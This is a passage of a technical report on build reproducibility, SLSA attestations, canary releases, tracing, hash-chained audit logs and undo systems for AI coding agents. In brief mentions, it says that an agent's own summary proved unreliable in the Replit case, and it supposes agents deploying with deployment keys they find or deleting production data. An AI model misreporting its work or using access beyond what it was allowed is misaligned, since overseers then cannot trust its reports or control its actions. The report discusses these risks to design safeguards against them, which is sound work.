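Other causes are harder to guess. The Reproducible Builds (2026) project, which coordinates this work across many operating systems, traced one inconsistent Debian package to the build machine's kernel version, which the build had copied into the package. Some digital signatures contain random numbers, and a careless attempt to make these signatures repeatable can reveal the private key.

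Dietrich and colleagues tested a tool that removes differences known to be harmless before comparing rebuilt packages with the published ones. They used 12,180 popular PyPI releases, according to the Reproducible Builds project's July report. Of the packages rebuilt with two existing tools, only 15.4 and 19.1 percent were identical to the published ones, but the comparison tool accepted 60.2 and 78.9 percent of those whose source also matched. This makes checking practical for far more packages, but a mistake in the tool's rules could hide a real attack. Comparing hashes avoids that risk because it needs no judgement about which differences matter.

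### What a matching hash proves

The auditor now knows that `labels.zip` is what commit `7f3a` produces with the listed tools and libraries, but not whether the code is correct. As Levsen puts it, insecure software remains insecure when built reproducibly. The hash also can't show who or what wrote the code, or whether an agent would write the same code again. It covers only the file, so the shop's settings or database could still make the program work incorrectly.

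Even the match between file and source depends on the build tools. If the shop and the auditor both use the same tampered compiler, they get the same bad file. Muto and Suzaki raise this objection in a paper summarised in the Reproducible Builds project's June report. They propose recording which files a build actually reads.

The source code archive that many projects publish with each release may also differ from the Git repository. In 2024 an attacker hid a backdoor in the compression tool xz, partly by putting a script that was not in Git into the release archives. Anyone rebuilding from those archives would have reproduced the backdoor. Similarly, a Debian developer can upload an archive that doesn't match the original project's version. The Reproducible Builds project (2025) noted this weakness when it described a new service that checks for such mismatches.

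### How Debian's rebuilders work

Debian distributes tens of thousands of packages, mostly as finished files. A program called rebuilderd checks them in four steps:

1. When Debian's own server builds a package, it writes a `.buildinfo` file that lists the exact versions of the tools and libraries it used.
2. The rebuilder reads the list and fetches those versions, including ones that Debian has since replaced.
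3. It builds the package from source in an isolated environment.
4. It compares the result with the file that Debian's users download.

Debian also has an older stress test, which builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. Its results page shows 95.4 percent of packages passing for the next release on ordinary PC processors. The test is good at finding hidden causes of variation, but neither build is the file that Debian distributes, so it can't detect tampering on Debian's build servers. Paul Gevers of Debian's release team says that some people call the rebuilders' test the "easy" one, but that it checks what matters to users.

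In May 2026, Levsen gave these shares of packages that the rebuilders had reproduced:

| Collection | Packages for ordinary PCs | Packages for any processor |
|---|---|---|
| Forky, the next release | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| Trixie, the current release | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.7% | 82.9% |

The low share for security updates is unfortunate because people install these quickly and with little scrutiny. But the collection is small, and only 15 source packages accounted for the failures on ordinary PCs.

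Users can check their own machines. On one system in Levsen's slides, 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible. An experimental tool refuses to install a package unless independent rebuilders have confirmed that it is reproducible. The package's dependencies have to pass too, so one unreproducible library can block every program that needs it. The protection also depends on the rebuilders being trustworthy. Levsen asked the audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him, and encouraged them to run their own rebuilders.

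These shares are far higher than is normal elsewhere. The Reproducible Builds project's February report describes a study by Solarin of 2,000 GitHub repositories with a Dockerfile, a set of instructions for packing a program together with the system files it needs. Only 56 percent produced a package, and 2.7 percent of those were identical when rebuilt. Changing the build settings raised the 2.7 percent to about 21 percent.

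### Debian's rule of May 2026

On May 10, 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". The day before, the team had begun to block new packages that the rebuilders can't reproduce, and existing ones that are no longer reproducible, from "testing", the collection that becomes the next release. That release is due in 2027, according to the programme of the hacker camp BornHack.

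Debian's reproducible-build rule is less strict in practice than the hard requirement described in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* (Rudra, 2026). Packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now, maintainers can ask for exceptions, and the team can ignore results for some processors. Levsen expects to be "rather liberal" about exceptions in this release and stricter in the next.

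Blocking regressions is still a sensible way to start, because few maintainers have to act immediately and the number of unreproducible packages can hardly grow. A company could apply the same rule to its own programs, which would stop an agent's change from making a reproducible build unreproducible unnoticed.

### What a SLSA attestation contains

Rebuilding everything takes a lot of computing and time. It takes less work to have the build service sign a statement about what it did. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a widely used framework for such statements, which it calls attestations. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025).

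An attestation for the label program would contain roughly the following:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| The finished file | `labels.zip`, with its hash starting `9e52` |
| The source | The shop's label repository, commit `7f3a` |
| The process | The build script on the main branch |
| The inputs | The barcode library 2.3.0 and the other libraries, with their hashes |
| The builder | The build service that ran the script |

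The build service signs the attestation, not the developer or the agent. Before deployment, a program checks that the signature comes from a build service the shop trusts, that the hash matches the file, and that the repository and build process are the ones the shop expects. Without the last check, an attacker could build a malicious program from another repository on the same service and get a valid signature.

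If production accepts only files that pass these checks, an agent cannot deploy uncommitted edits from a laptop, even if it finds deployment keys. It would have to commit the edits and let the build service run.

SLSA has separate levels for the build and for the source. SLSA's *Security levels* describes the build levels, and SLSA's *What's new* explains how version 1.2 reorganised the source levels:

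| Level | Build | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build ran | Version control |
| 2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | A preserved history, with a record of how each version came about |
| 3 | A hardened service that resists tampering during the build | Technical rules that apply continuously, such as required tests |
| 4 | None | Agreement by two trusted people to every change |

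Build level 3 matters when agents can edit build scripts. These scripts run on the build service, but at level 3 they can't access the key that signs attestations, so an agent can't use them to forge one. The source levels cover review. A company at the highest build level but only the first source level would have excellent proof of where its program came from, but no assurance that anyone had read the code. Merging agents' changes automatically, without a second person, would normally fall short of source level 4.

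An intruder who controls the build service, as happened at SolarWinds, can have it sign a false attestation. Bastin and Galowicz, whose work also appears in the June report, therefore build their software on two unrelated platforms and compare the hashes, which they consider a stronger guarantee than attestations alone. Arko and Asad instead use Kettle, a build system that runs on specially protected processors. The hardware signs the record, so users have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of whoever operates the build service.

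A record of the build software, like a record of an agent's version, makes it easier to find everything made with a faulty tool. Cannon points out that this works even if nobody can reproduce the files exactly.

### Rebuilding an old version for a rollback

Suppose the shop wants to go back to Monday's label program because version 2.3.1 of the barcode library prints unreadable codes. If it rebuilds Monday's commit with the original setting, "2.3 or later", the build fetches 2.3.1 again and the codes are still unreadable. Pinning the version to 2.3.0 avoids this, but the build fails if the library's maintainers have removed that version.

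Such losses are common over a few years. F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, checks whether an app's build is reproducible when it publishes the app. Nanni and colleagues, whose study the July report summarises, tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this check between 2018 and early 2026. They succeeded with 83 percent, and missing dependencies caused 76 percent of the failures. Of the rebuilt versions, 94 percent were still identical to the originals. So about 78 percent of all the versions still gave the same file, and most of the rest could not be built.

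Better records of a build's inputs make the build much easier to reproduce. Each build in the package collection Nix specifies its inputs exactly. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann studied ten years of Nix's history and could recreate nearly all the old build environments and packages, according to the June report. Up to 93 percent of the rebuilt files were identical to the originals for 2024, and considerably fewer for the early years.

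A build can depend on something that isn't in any list of libraries. In May 2026 a developer found that a build of the text-search program grep no longer matched a copy that a rebuilder had recently confirmed, because the build downloads translations from a website. The developer suggested rebuilding confirmed packages at growing intervals, since a test on the first day can't show that the output will change later.

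For an ordinary rollback, keeping the old built file is quicker and safer than rebuilding it, because the file is exactly the program that ran before. Its attestation shows which commit it came from. The team needs a new build only if it wants the old version with one repair added, such as a security fix. For that build, it should store its own copies of the libraries and tools.

### Do agents' projects build on a clean machine?

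An agent working on a developer's laptop can use libraries that happen to be installed there without listing them as dependencies. The program then runs on the laptop but fails on the build server. Two studies have measured how often agents' projects run on a machine with nothing extra installed. This is a much easier test to pass than producing identical files.

In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini 100 tasks each. Of the 300 projects, 68.3 percent ran without repair. Missing libraries caused only about a tenth of the failures, and most of the rest were ordinary programming errors. Fourteen projects counted as failures did run but needed an outside service such as a database.

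Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, repeated the exercise with 50 new tasks in four programming languages, making 600 projects. This time each agent could see the error messages and try again up to ten times. Between 94 and 100 percent of the projects in each language eventually ran, whichever agent wrote them. The success rates on the first attempt varied widely, and some are very different from the earlier study's:

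| Agent and language | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Java | 80% | 18% |
| Claude Code, JavaScript | 60% | 96% |
| Gemini, Python | 100% | 32% |
| Codex, Python | 87.5% | 88% |

The studies used different agent versions, tasks and instructions. In the second, agents had to give exact versions of every library, including indirect ones, so they had many more chances to name a version that doesn't exist or is incompatible. Whatever caused the difference in results, a single success rate is a poor guide to how an agent will do on another team's projects.

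Neither study compares agents' code with people's, which often fails this test too. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study in which only 25 percent of researchers' files in the statistics language R ran on the first attempt. Those files were written for research, not production, so the figure doesn't show that agents do better.

Agents' choice of libraries also varies from run to run. Vangala and Malik ran Claude Code three times on each task, and it never listed the same set of libraries in all three runs. The average overlap between runs was 7 to 14 percent, depending on the language. It added at least one outside library in 91.8 percent of cases where the task needed none. A security team that has approved the libraries in one version therefore has to check the libraries again if an agent rewrites the program from scratch.

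Pinning solves this for existing code, provided the team commits the dependency list that worked and not the agent's first attempt. The repairs are usually easy once the agent has the error message. In the second study, 28 of Claude Code's 32 first-attempt failures in C++ happened because the code needed a system library that wasn't on the machine, and Claude Code repaired all 28. A team can get most of this benefit by having the agent build the code in an empty container before it opens the pull request.

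## Canary releases and tracing: finding the change behind a failure

An attestation links a running program to its commit. To link a failure to a commit, a team also has to know which version of which program failed, and that has to come from records the system makes while it runs. A system is observable if engineers can work out from such records what is happening inside it.

### One failing request

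Suppose a coding agent changes how a shop's checkout program confirms that items are in stock. Version 211 sent the stock service one request for the whole basket, but version 212 sends a separate request for each item. An office manager with 250 different items in the basket presses "Pay", waits ten seconds and gets an error.

A metric is a number that a system measures repeatedly, such as the share of checkout requests that fail each minute. Metrics take little storage and are good for raising an alarm, but the checkout metric shows only that failures have become more common.

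A log is a list of time-stamped entries, each about a single event. An entry in the checkout's log records that the checkout timed out after waiting ten seconds for the stock service. The stock service's log for those ten seconds contains only successful lookups, although the checkout's entry might lead an engineer to suspect the stock service.

A trace follows one request through every service it reaches. The first service gives the request an ID and passes it on, and each service records its own part of the work, called a span, under that ID:

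| Span | Service and version | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle the payment | Checkout 212 | 10 s | Error |
| Look up the address | Customers 40 | 0.02 s | Success |
| Look up stock, about 200 times | Stock 57 | 0.05 s each | Success |

The trace shows that the checkout made about 200 lookups where one used to be enough. Comparing failure rates by version label then shows whether the release is at fault or this customer was unlucky. In the past hour, checkout version 211 failed on 190 of 190,000 requests (0.1 percent) and version 212 on 60 of 10,000 (0.6 percent). Grouping the failures by the stock service's version would not help, because every request used version 57. Every service, including those that report no errors, therefore has to label its spans with its version. The attestation for checkout version 212 identifies the commit, and the authorship record, if there is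 one, identifies the agent's session.

Many changes, such as an edited setting or a resized database, have no version number. DevToCash's *Build a 'What Changed?' Agent* (2026) describes a tool that collects changes from six sources, including deployments, settings, feature switches and Terraform, and puts them on one timeline. It ranks them by how close in time they were to the start of the problem and how much of the failing service they affect. If a source doesn't record who made a change, the tool enters "unknown" instead of guessing. It also treats commit messages as untrusted text, because somebody could hide instructions to the agent in them. The ranking lists possible causes but doesn't confirm which one is responsible, and the tool looks back just one hour, so it would miss an older change whose effects appeared later.

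### Comparing a new version with the old one

The checkout figures above come from a canary release, in which the shop sends 5 percent of its traffic to the new version and leaves the rest on the old one. It compares the two groups over the same hour, since traffic at noon differs from traffic at midnight. If the new version does clearly worse, a program sends everyone back to the old one without waiting for a person.

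"Clearly worse" needs a threshold. At the old version's failure rate, 10,000 requests should produce about 10 errors, and chance alone usually gives between 4 and 16. Suppose the shop rolls back automatically at 20 or more. The chance of a rollback after one hour is then:

| Share of requests the new fault affects | Expected errors, including the usual 10 | Chance of a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.3% |
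| 1 in 100 | 110 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 53% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10.1 | 0.4% |

The canary is very good at catching the large fault but useless for catching the rarest one, which occurs about 48 times a day once all 200,000 hourly requests go to the new version. That is serious if the fault charges customers twice. The checkout may also record each double charge as a success, and then the fault would not appear in any error rate.

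Waiting longer helps only a little. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 fault at least once, the shop needs about 300,000 requests, which take 30 hours at this canary's size. By then the canary has also produced about 300 ordinary errors, so the fault would stand out only if it caused an error message that the old version never produced. Repeated checks also cause more false alarms. If the shop applied its threshold every hour for a day, it would roll back about 8 percent of good releases.

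Large companies roll out a release in steps. According to paddo, Vercel releases to 5, 10, 25 and then 50 percent of users, with six hours at each stage, so a release takes a day to reach everyone. Amazon starts with one machine and takes most of a week. A quiet service might receive hardly any requests in that time, so Amazon can also require a minimum number, such as 100 requests to a particular function, before it judges a release. Graphite's *how amazon deploys code* adds that several versions can be rolling out at once, with the morning's release in a late stage while the afternoon's is just starting.

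The length of a canary release matters more when agents write the changes. If agents finish 20 changes a day and a canary takes a day, the team must either test all 20 together, in which case a bad result doesn't show which change caused it, or run several versions side by side.

Automatic rollback can be quick because the old version is still running. Slack's *deploy safety* reports many automatic rollbacks that kept the effect on customers below ten minutes. Slack first spent a quarter building the monitoring, then another checking that its alarms matched real problems while people rolled back releases by hand. This order makes sense because a badly set alarm would otherwise keep blocking good releases.

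A canary protects users only from faults in the program they are running. Both versions normally use the same database, so a migration that drops a column affects everyone at once, and a rollback doesn't correct wrong values that the canary has already written. Some faults also take too long to notice. Anthropic spent several weeks testing one of the changes that made Claude Code worse and found no regression. As paddo points out, a six-hour trial doesn't reveal a problem that users start complaining about three weeks later.

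### What Stripe's rollback figures leave open

Stripe's reported 5,978 releases and 1,100 automatic rollbacks come to about 16 releases and three rollbacks a day. The figures probably come from Stripe's annual letter for 2023 (Stripe, 2024), which Stripe says covers its approach to reliability. If so, they predate the spread of coding agents and can't show how agents' changes perform.

A1 Engineering's *Highlights from Stripe's annual 2023 letter* describes Stripe's release process. A change must pass around 1.4 million tests and a rehearsal with artificial traffic. It then goes to one production machine, then to 0.5, 1, 5 and 20 percent of real traffic. At each step, the company checks 55,000 metrics. If something looks abnormal, Stripe withdraws the machines with the new code and sends their traffic to machines running an older version.

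About 18 percent of releases failed these checks. The tests may have missed many faults that the gradual release then caught, or many of the alarms may have been false. Even rare false alarms add up across so many metrics. If the metrics varied independently and each had a one in 270,000 chance of raising a false alarm during a release, false alarms alone would cause about 1,100 rollbacks a year. Real metrics often move together, so this isn't an estimate for Stripe, but it shows why the total number of rollbacks is weak evidence of how many real faults the checks caught.

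The total also leaves out the faulty releases that passed and the number of customers each bad release reached before its rollback. Reliability is better evidence on both. paddo reports reliability above 99.999 percent for the year. Stripe's later *Opening remarks and product keynote* reports 99.9996 percent for the company's most important services, while it was merging over a thousand pull requests a day. If that figure is a share of time, it allows about two minutes of complete outage a year. Such high reliability suggests that few bad releases spread far, though an average can hide a fault that badly affects a handful of customers.

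### Microsoft, November 2026: a fault from July

On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed worldwide and took down much of Microsoft 365. Woodruff (2026) reports in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the failure. The case is still useful because both safeguards described above, gradual release and rollback, failed.

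In July, Microsoft had updated the gateway servers that pass traffic to its email service. The update contained a defect in how tasks on a server share a lock, which lets only one task at a time use something. Under heavy load, so many tasks competed for the lock that the server ran out of processing power and memory. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The defect is worse on machines with many processor cores, but the tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer.

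Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version of November 20, lists three conditions that together set off the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal. Its preliminary report had attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14 percent, to an unrelated issue the day before.

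The system's automatic protection then spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to one that was still working but had the same defect. If 100 servers share the traffic equally, losing 14 raises the load on each of the others by 16 percent, and losing 80 leaves the last 20 with five times their normal load. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of Microsoft's gateway servers were unresponsive.

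The first signs had come much earlier. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) reports that the Teams traffic moved just after 8 p.m. New York time on November 11, and that Microsoft saw only scattered server failures for the next 15 hours. Rolling back recent updates had no effect, because the defect was older than all of them. Restarting servers didn't help for long either, since the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage*, and Constantin give the steps that worked:

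1. Engineers wrote an update that returned the faulty Windows code to its earlier behaviour.
2. They took a group of servers offline, installed the update and restarted them.
3. They returned capacity to production gradually and continued with the next groups.

This was closer to a revert than a rollback, since later changes stayed in place. Microsoft started deploying the update about 15 hours after recognising the problem. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes in Woodruff's account, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026) gives matching start and end times from Microsoft's report, though some reports say it lasted about 12 hours.

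Some of the damage was permanent. Microsoft found no lost business email, but some messages to personal mailboxes inactive for over 30 days expired before delivery, as Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) reports from the final version.

Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible, wrote that the company's normal rollback, staged releases and feature flags were "unable to quickly revert the change". A flag lets engineers switch a feature off without a new release, but only if they built the flag in beforehand. Restoring the pre-July version on every server would presumably also have removed more than three months of later fixes. Frequent releases make this problem worse. At Stripe's rate of 16 a day, rolling back to before a 100-day-old fault would undo about 1,600 later releases.

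A larger canary wouldn't have helped, because the conditions that triggered the defect hadn't yet occurred together. Version labels would have been little help during the outage, because there was no healthy group on the old code to compare with. Labeling each server's hardware might have been more useful, because machines with more cores would probably have failed more readily. Microsoft would have had to test the new code under peak load on its newest machines to catch the defect before release.

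### What to log when an agent acts

If a fault like this came from an agent, engineers might have to explain a session that ended months ago. By then the agent has no memory of it, so they need a record that someone kept at the time. For the checkout change, a useful record would contain at least the following:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction, and who gave it | "Show customers which item is out of stock", from Priya, 13:50 |
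| Tool call | The exact deployment command and its inputs |
| Credential | Deployment token no. 14, without the secret itself |
| Target | The checkout service in production |
| Result | Success; version 212 is live |
| Resulting commit | `b81e` |

The log should record the target's environment as well as its ID, because an ID alone can be misleading, as it may have been at PocketOS. If a person approved the action, the log should also include the exact text they saw. That record would answer the main open question about Amazon's Cost Explorer outage.

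The program that carries out the agent's tool calls should write the log, and the agent's credentials shouldn't allow changes to it. An agent's own summary is weaker evidence, as the Replit case showed. The program should also write an entry before and after it runs each command. If it writes only afterwards and crashes halfway through a deletion, the most important action will be missing from the log.

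OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises metrics, logs and traces, has conventions for AI systems that represent an agent's work as a trace, with spans for running the agent, calling a model and using a tool. The standard fields include the model requested, the model that answered, the number of tokens, the tool's name and a conversation ID. Recording the text of instructions, the model's answers and the inputs and results of tools is optional. In 2025 the project still marked these conventions as in development, so field names could change. They had no dedicated field for the credential an agent used or the commit it produced, but a team can add its own field for the credential and use OpenTelemetry's general version control fields for the commit.

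### How chained hashes reveal a changed log

Someone who wants to hide a mistake could edit the log later. Teams can make this detectable by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it, much as a Git commit includes the ID of its parent:

| Entry | Action | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the orders table | `0000` | `3fa1` |
| 2 | Deletes 40 orders | `3fa1` | `c27e` |
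| 3 | Opens a pull request | `c27e` | `88b0` |

If somebody changes "Deletes" to "Reads" in entry 2, the entry's hash changes to, say, `5d13`. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, `c27e`, so anyone who recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch.

An intruder with full access could recompute every later hash too, or delete the last few entries, which leaves a valid but shorter chain. The team therefore must regularly copy the latest hash to a place the intruder can't reach, such as another company's account. If it does this every hour, someone can still rewrite entries made since the last copy undetected, but not earlier ones. The chain doesn't restore the original text, and it can't show that an entry was true or that the program logged every action.

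### What logs miss, and what they shouldn't contain

An agent can do a lot in one logged action. If it writes and runs a script, the log may contain only the command `python fix.py`, while the script changes thousands of rows. The team needs a saved copy of the script and the database's own log to see what happened. If the database log records only that a price changed to $20, the team still can't use that entry to restore the old price.

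Traces take up so much space that many teams keep only a sample. If the shop kept 1 percent of its traces, it would capture one of its 48 daily double charges about every two days. A common remedy is to keep every trace that ends in an error, but that doesn't help with double charges that the checkout records as successes.

But keeping everything can expose sensitive data. An agent's tool results can include customers' addresses or a password from a settings file, and a complete log copies them to a place where more people may be able to read them. Filters can remove text that looks like a password or card number before the program writes the entry, but they miss unusual formats. DevToCash's stricter tool records which settings changed without reading their values. It leaves out Kubernetes' stored secrets entirely, because permission to list them is also permission to read them. An engineer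 using the tool can see that the tax rate changed, but has to find the old rate elsewhere.

Erasure requests pose the same problem for a hash chain as for Dolt's history, and keeping personal details in a separate store again avoids it. If the log contains a hash of those details, the shop should add a random value to them before hashing and delete that value along with them. Otherwise someone could recover a deleted phone number by hashing every possible number until one matched.

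## Undo systems built for agents

A log shows what an agent did but doesn't reverse it. Most coding agents now have an undo function, and researchers have built systems that let agents undo their own work. Both restore files well but are much worse at reversing changes on another company's servers.

### Checkpoints in coding tools

Claude Code saves a checkpoint at every prompt. According to Anthropic, it keeps file copies for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Rewinding to a checkpoint usually doesn't undo edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts.

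Cursor saves checkpoints of the files its agent has modified. It stores them on the user's own machine, separately from Git. Users may be unable to restore these checkpoints fully, or at all, when agents work most independently. According to a reply in the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, cloud and background sessions have no restore button by design. In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a user of a test version reports that restoring reversed only the main agent's edits.

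Google's Gemini CLI copies all the project's files into a hidden second Git repository just before making an edit the user has approved. According to Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*, restoring the files also brings back the conversation and offers the same edit again, so the user can run, change or ignore it. The feature is off by default. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, saves the affected files before each request. VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* explains the limits more clearly than the other guides, and refers users to each outside service's own recovery controls for anything the saved files don't cover.

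| Tool | What it restores | File changes made by shell commands | Remote services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed with its editing tools, and the conversation | Not tracked | Not restored |
| Cursor | Files the agent modified | Not documented | Not documented |
| Gemini CLI | All project files and the conversation | Not documented | Not documented |
| VS Code | Affected files and the chat | Not reversed | Not reversed |
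| Copilot CLI | The whole workspace | Restored | Not documented |

Restoring Gemini CLI's full copy should also reverse a shell command's changes to project files, if a checkpoint exists from before the command ran. Copilot CLI explicitly reverses such changes, but GitHub warns that rewinding also removes the user's own edits since the snapshot, deletes any file created since then, and can't be undone.

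Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* can also roll back connected databases because Replit hosts them. None of the other tools could have restored PocketOS's volume.

### Four classes of action

Planning researchers call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions returns the world to its earlier state, as Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, explain. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, write the simplest case, with one reversing action *a*⁻¹, as

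exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

This means that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ has the same effect as doing nothing. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but another action can make the result acceptable. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. Zhai and colleagues' remaining class is actions that change nothing, which they call "idempotent". "Read-only" is a clearer name, because idempotent normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to $20 is idempotent in that sense, even though it changes the shop's data.

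Six things an agent might do for the shop fall into these classes:

| Action | Class | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Read-only | None needed |
| Switch on a feature | Reversible | Switch it off |
| Create a new file | Reversible | Delete it |
| Book a courier | Compensable | Cancel and pay a fee |
| Email customers a wrong price | Compensable | Send a correction |
| Delete a table that has no backup | Irreversible | None |

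A command's class also depends on the circumstances. Creating a file overwrites any existing file with the same name, and deleting the new file doesn't restore the old contents. In April 2026, deleting a volume through Railway's API was irreversible for customers. From May, they had 48 hours to undo it because Railway had started delaying the deletion.

Zhai and colleagues prove that if an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can avoid the work of compensating for it. If the action was irreversible, no algorithm can fully satisfy the user. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the practical advice is sound. A better model can't unsend an email, but a company can reduce these problems by adding a cancel function to its tools or having agents do the irreversible steps last.

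Software could also use the classes to stop an agent before it acts. Kang and colleagues had people record, for each tool, which other tool reverses it and what the reversal loses. Before each change, their program looks for a complete sequence of steps to undo it, scores that sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step, and blocks the change if the score is below 0.8.

They tested the program with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Weaker models did better on airline bookings, but the strongest often did worse, and one model's score in the shop fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so safety may justify some of the loss, although customers who ask for something irreversible usually want it done.

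### Sagas

Database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described sagas in 1987 as a way to handle long sequences of changes that a single transaction can't cover. Each step has a compensating action. If a step fails, the program runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order.

Suppose an agent sells the shop's last lamp:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
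| 1 | Reserve the lamp | Release it |
| 2 | Charge $40 | Refund $40 |
| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the booking |

If the courier has no vans, the program refunds the $40 and then releases the lamp. If it released the lamp first, a second customer could buy it while the first was still waiting for the refund. If the refund then failed, two people would have paid for one lamp.

Other users can see a saga's effects before it finishes. A customer who looked while the lamp was reserved saw "sold out" and may have gone elsewhere, and compensation can't undo that. A compensation can also fail, for instance if the customer has closed the card account. And if the connection drops during step 2, it's unclear whether there is anything to refund.

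Using agents also raises the question of who writes the compensations. According to Kang and colleagues' summary, SagaLLM generates them while planning the work. This saves programmers a lot of effort, but an error in a generated refund step may go unnoticed until a customer needs the refund. Kang and colleagues also tested their own simplified saga system, which raised the scores of four of the six models on airline tasks but lowered the scores of five on shop tasks. Because their system was only an adaptation, these results are weak evidence about SagaLLM itself.

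### STRATUS

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a group of agents that repairs cloud services without human help. Separate agents detect, diagnose and try to fix faults. Since a wrong diagnosis can make an outage worse, STRATUS runs each attempted repair as a transaction of limited length that it can undo.

In STRATUS, as Kang and colleagues describe it, an undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, and a single number measures how bad the system's condition is. If that number is no higher after the repair than before, STRATUS commits the transaction. Otherwise it aborts the transaction and undoes the actions on the stack, starting with the latest. Chen and colleagues call this guarantee transactional no-regression.

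In a simplified example, the shop's stock service is failing and the severity number is the count of active alarms:

| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms before | 3 | 3 |
| Actions | Raises the memory limit, then changes a network rule | Corrects a port number in the settings |
| Alarms after | 5 | 1 |
| Decision | Abort: restore the network rule, then the memory limit | Commit |

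Without the undo, the second attempt would have started with five alarms and two misleading new settings.

The rule can make the wrong decision when the number doesn't reflect the system's actual state. If a repair deletes 40 orders without raising an alarm, STRATUS commits it. If traffic rises during a good repair, the alarms may increase and STRATUS may undo it. The rule also blocks any repair that needs two transactions if the first temporarily makes things worse, because STRATUS undoes the first before the second can run.

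On benchmarks of cloud faults, *STRATUS* did at least 1.5 times as well as earlier agents for the same job. The agents differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of undo.

### AgentRewind

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured that effect by running the same agent with and without the AgentRewind system. Each time the model makes a decision, the system saves a checkpoint of the agent's context (everything the model is given as input, such as instructions and earlier results) and the files in its working folder.

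When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it does the following:

1. It reads a list of earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each.
2. It picks one and writes a short note on what it has learned, such as a setting that destroyed files.
3. AgentRewind restores the files and the context to that point and adds the note to the context.
4. The agent continues from there.

To test this, Zhuang and colleagues adapted 82 engineering tasks from five existing benchmarks. Each task has five to 12 related requirements in a fixed order, hidden from the agent. Whenever the agent submits its work, a program reports the first requirement the work doesn't meet. A run fails after five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement.

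One task was to repair a library for astronomical images and catalogue a collection without changing its six deliberately broken files. An agent without undo repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files. The replacements it later made didn't match the originals. A second agent had to start from scratch after each failure, with notes on earlier attempts. It lost its good repairs each time and never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake with the setting, went back to just before it, and finished the task with the repairs intact.

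The overall results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, including versions with one part of AgentRewind removed, were:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but adds no note | 51.2% |

Two of the three partial versions did worse than no rewinding. Rewinding an agent's context but not its files leaves it with changes it has no record of making. An agent that gets no note may repeat the mistake. This supports Replit's decision to restore the agent's memory to the same point as the code and data.

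AgentRewind also improved results with two other programs for running the agent, by 23.2 and 15.8 percentage points. In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues let the agent retry 50 failed runs from the same state. It completed 30 percent with rewinding, compared with 8 percent without.

The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7 to 83.1 percent. The adapted tasks involve many steps that ordinary tools can't undo, so an undo system has more opportunities to help. Runs had no limit on time or tokens, so the success rates don't reflect how much of either the extra attempts used.

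### When a restored agent repeats a payment

AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the working folder. Suppose it saves a checkpoint at 14:00, the agent refunds a customer $40 at 14:01, and at 14:05 the agent gets stuck and rewinds to the checkpoint. The customer still has the money, but the restored context contains the refund task and no record that the agent completed it. Unless the agent mentioned the refund in its note, it may well send another. Refunds made before 14:00 won't be repeated, because AgentRewind restores those steps from its log without running them again.

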